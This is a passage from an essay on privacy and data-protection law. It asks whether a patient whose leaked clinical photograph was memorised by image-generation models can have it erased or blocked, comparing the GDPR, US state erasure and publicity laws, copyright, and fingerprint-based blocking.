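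The GDPR doesn't cover some of these copies, including those held by a hobbyist for purely personal use, or by a company that has no establishment in the EU and neither offers anything to people there nor monitors them. Developers can suppress a memorised photograph and sometimes train it away, so Human Rights Watch's claim that models trained on the old version of LAION-5B "cannot forget" the removed pictures is too strong. But developers can't recall copies of a model they have released openly.

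### The United States

The United States has no general federal right to erasure, so the patient's rights depend on the state she lives in. California lets residents ask larger businesses to delete personal information, but only information that the business collected from them. A company that scraped her photograph from a website could argue that it collected nothing from her. The law also exempts much "publicly available" information. She would have to argue successfully that this exemption doesn't cover the photograph because she had restricted it to her surgeon.

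Hong and colleagues criticise such exemptions. They want lawmakers to rethink what "publicly available" means, to limit indiscriminate scraping. Her case supports their argument, since the photograph was public only because somebody had leaked it.

Some states also recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control commercial uses of their name or likeness. Ohio and Indiana protect a person's image only if it has commercial value, which an athlete can easily show but a patient usually can't. The statutes in New York and California cover ordinary people too, but are aimed at uses such as advertising and merchandise. A near-copy that a model outputs by accident may not count as such a use. The people in T-shirt photographs have a better argument than the patient does, because somebody presumably paid to use their likeness.

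Copyright may be more useful to her. She could ask the surgeon's practice to assign her the copyright in the photograph, and could then send takedown notices to websites in her own name.

### Sending a photograph to have a photograph blocked

A company that has never heard of the patient needs a reference photograph or a face embedding to recognise her face. She would have to send it a clear picture of herself, even though she may have good reason to distrust it. Under the GDPR, a face embedding used to identify someone is biometric data, which Article 9 protects in the same way as health data. She can consent to its use, but the company has to keep the embedding for as long as it maintains the block, so the block ends if she later asks the company to delete it.

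If she only wants to stop one photograph from appearing, the company needs much less from her. She could use her own computer to make an image fingerprint that still matches after small changes to the photograph, and send only that. The company could compare it with training files and generated pictures without learning to recognise her elsewhere. I recommend this for the clinical photograph, but it would probably miss a shop model whose face appears with a different shirt each time.

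Removing names from the data protects people if the data leak, but it can also leave the company unable to tell them about the leak, as OpenAI found with its users' 53 images. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company doesn't have to keep identifying details just to answer requests, but people can supply the missing information themselves. For an unnamed clinical photograph, that probably means supplying another photograph.

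That option helps only people who already suspect that the company has their picture. Companies that collect data from elsewhere normally have to inform the people concerned, and the EDPB insists that the exception for impossible or disproportionate effort applies only when its conditions are fully met. A company with millions of unnamed faces may well meet those conditions. It could try to identify the people with face-recognition software in order to notify them, but doing so would itself intrude on their privacy.
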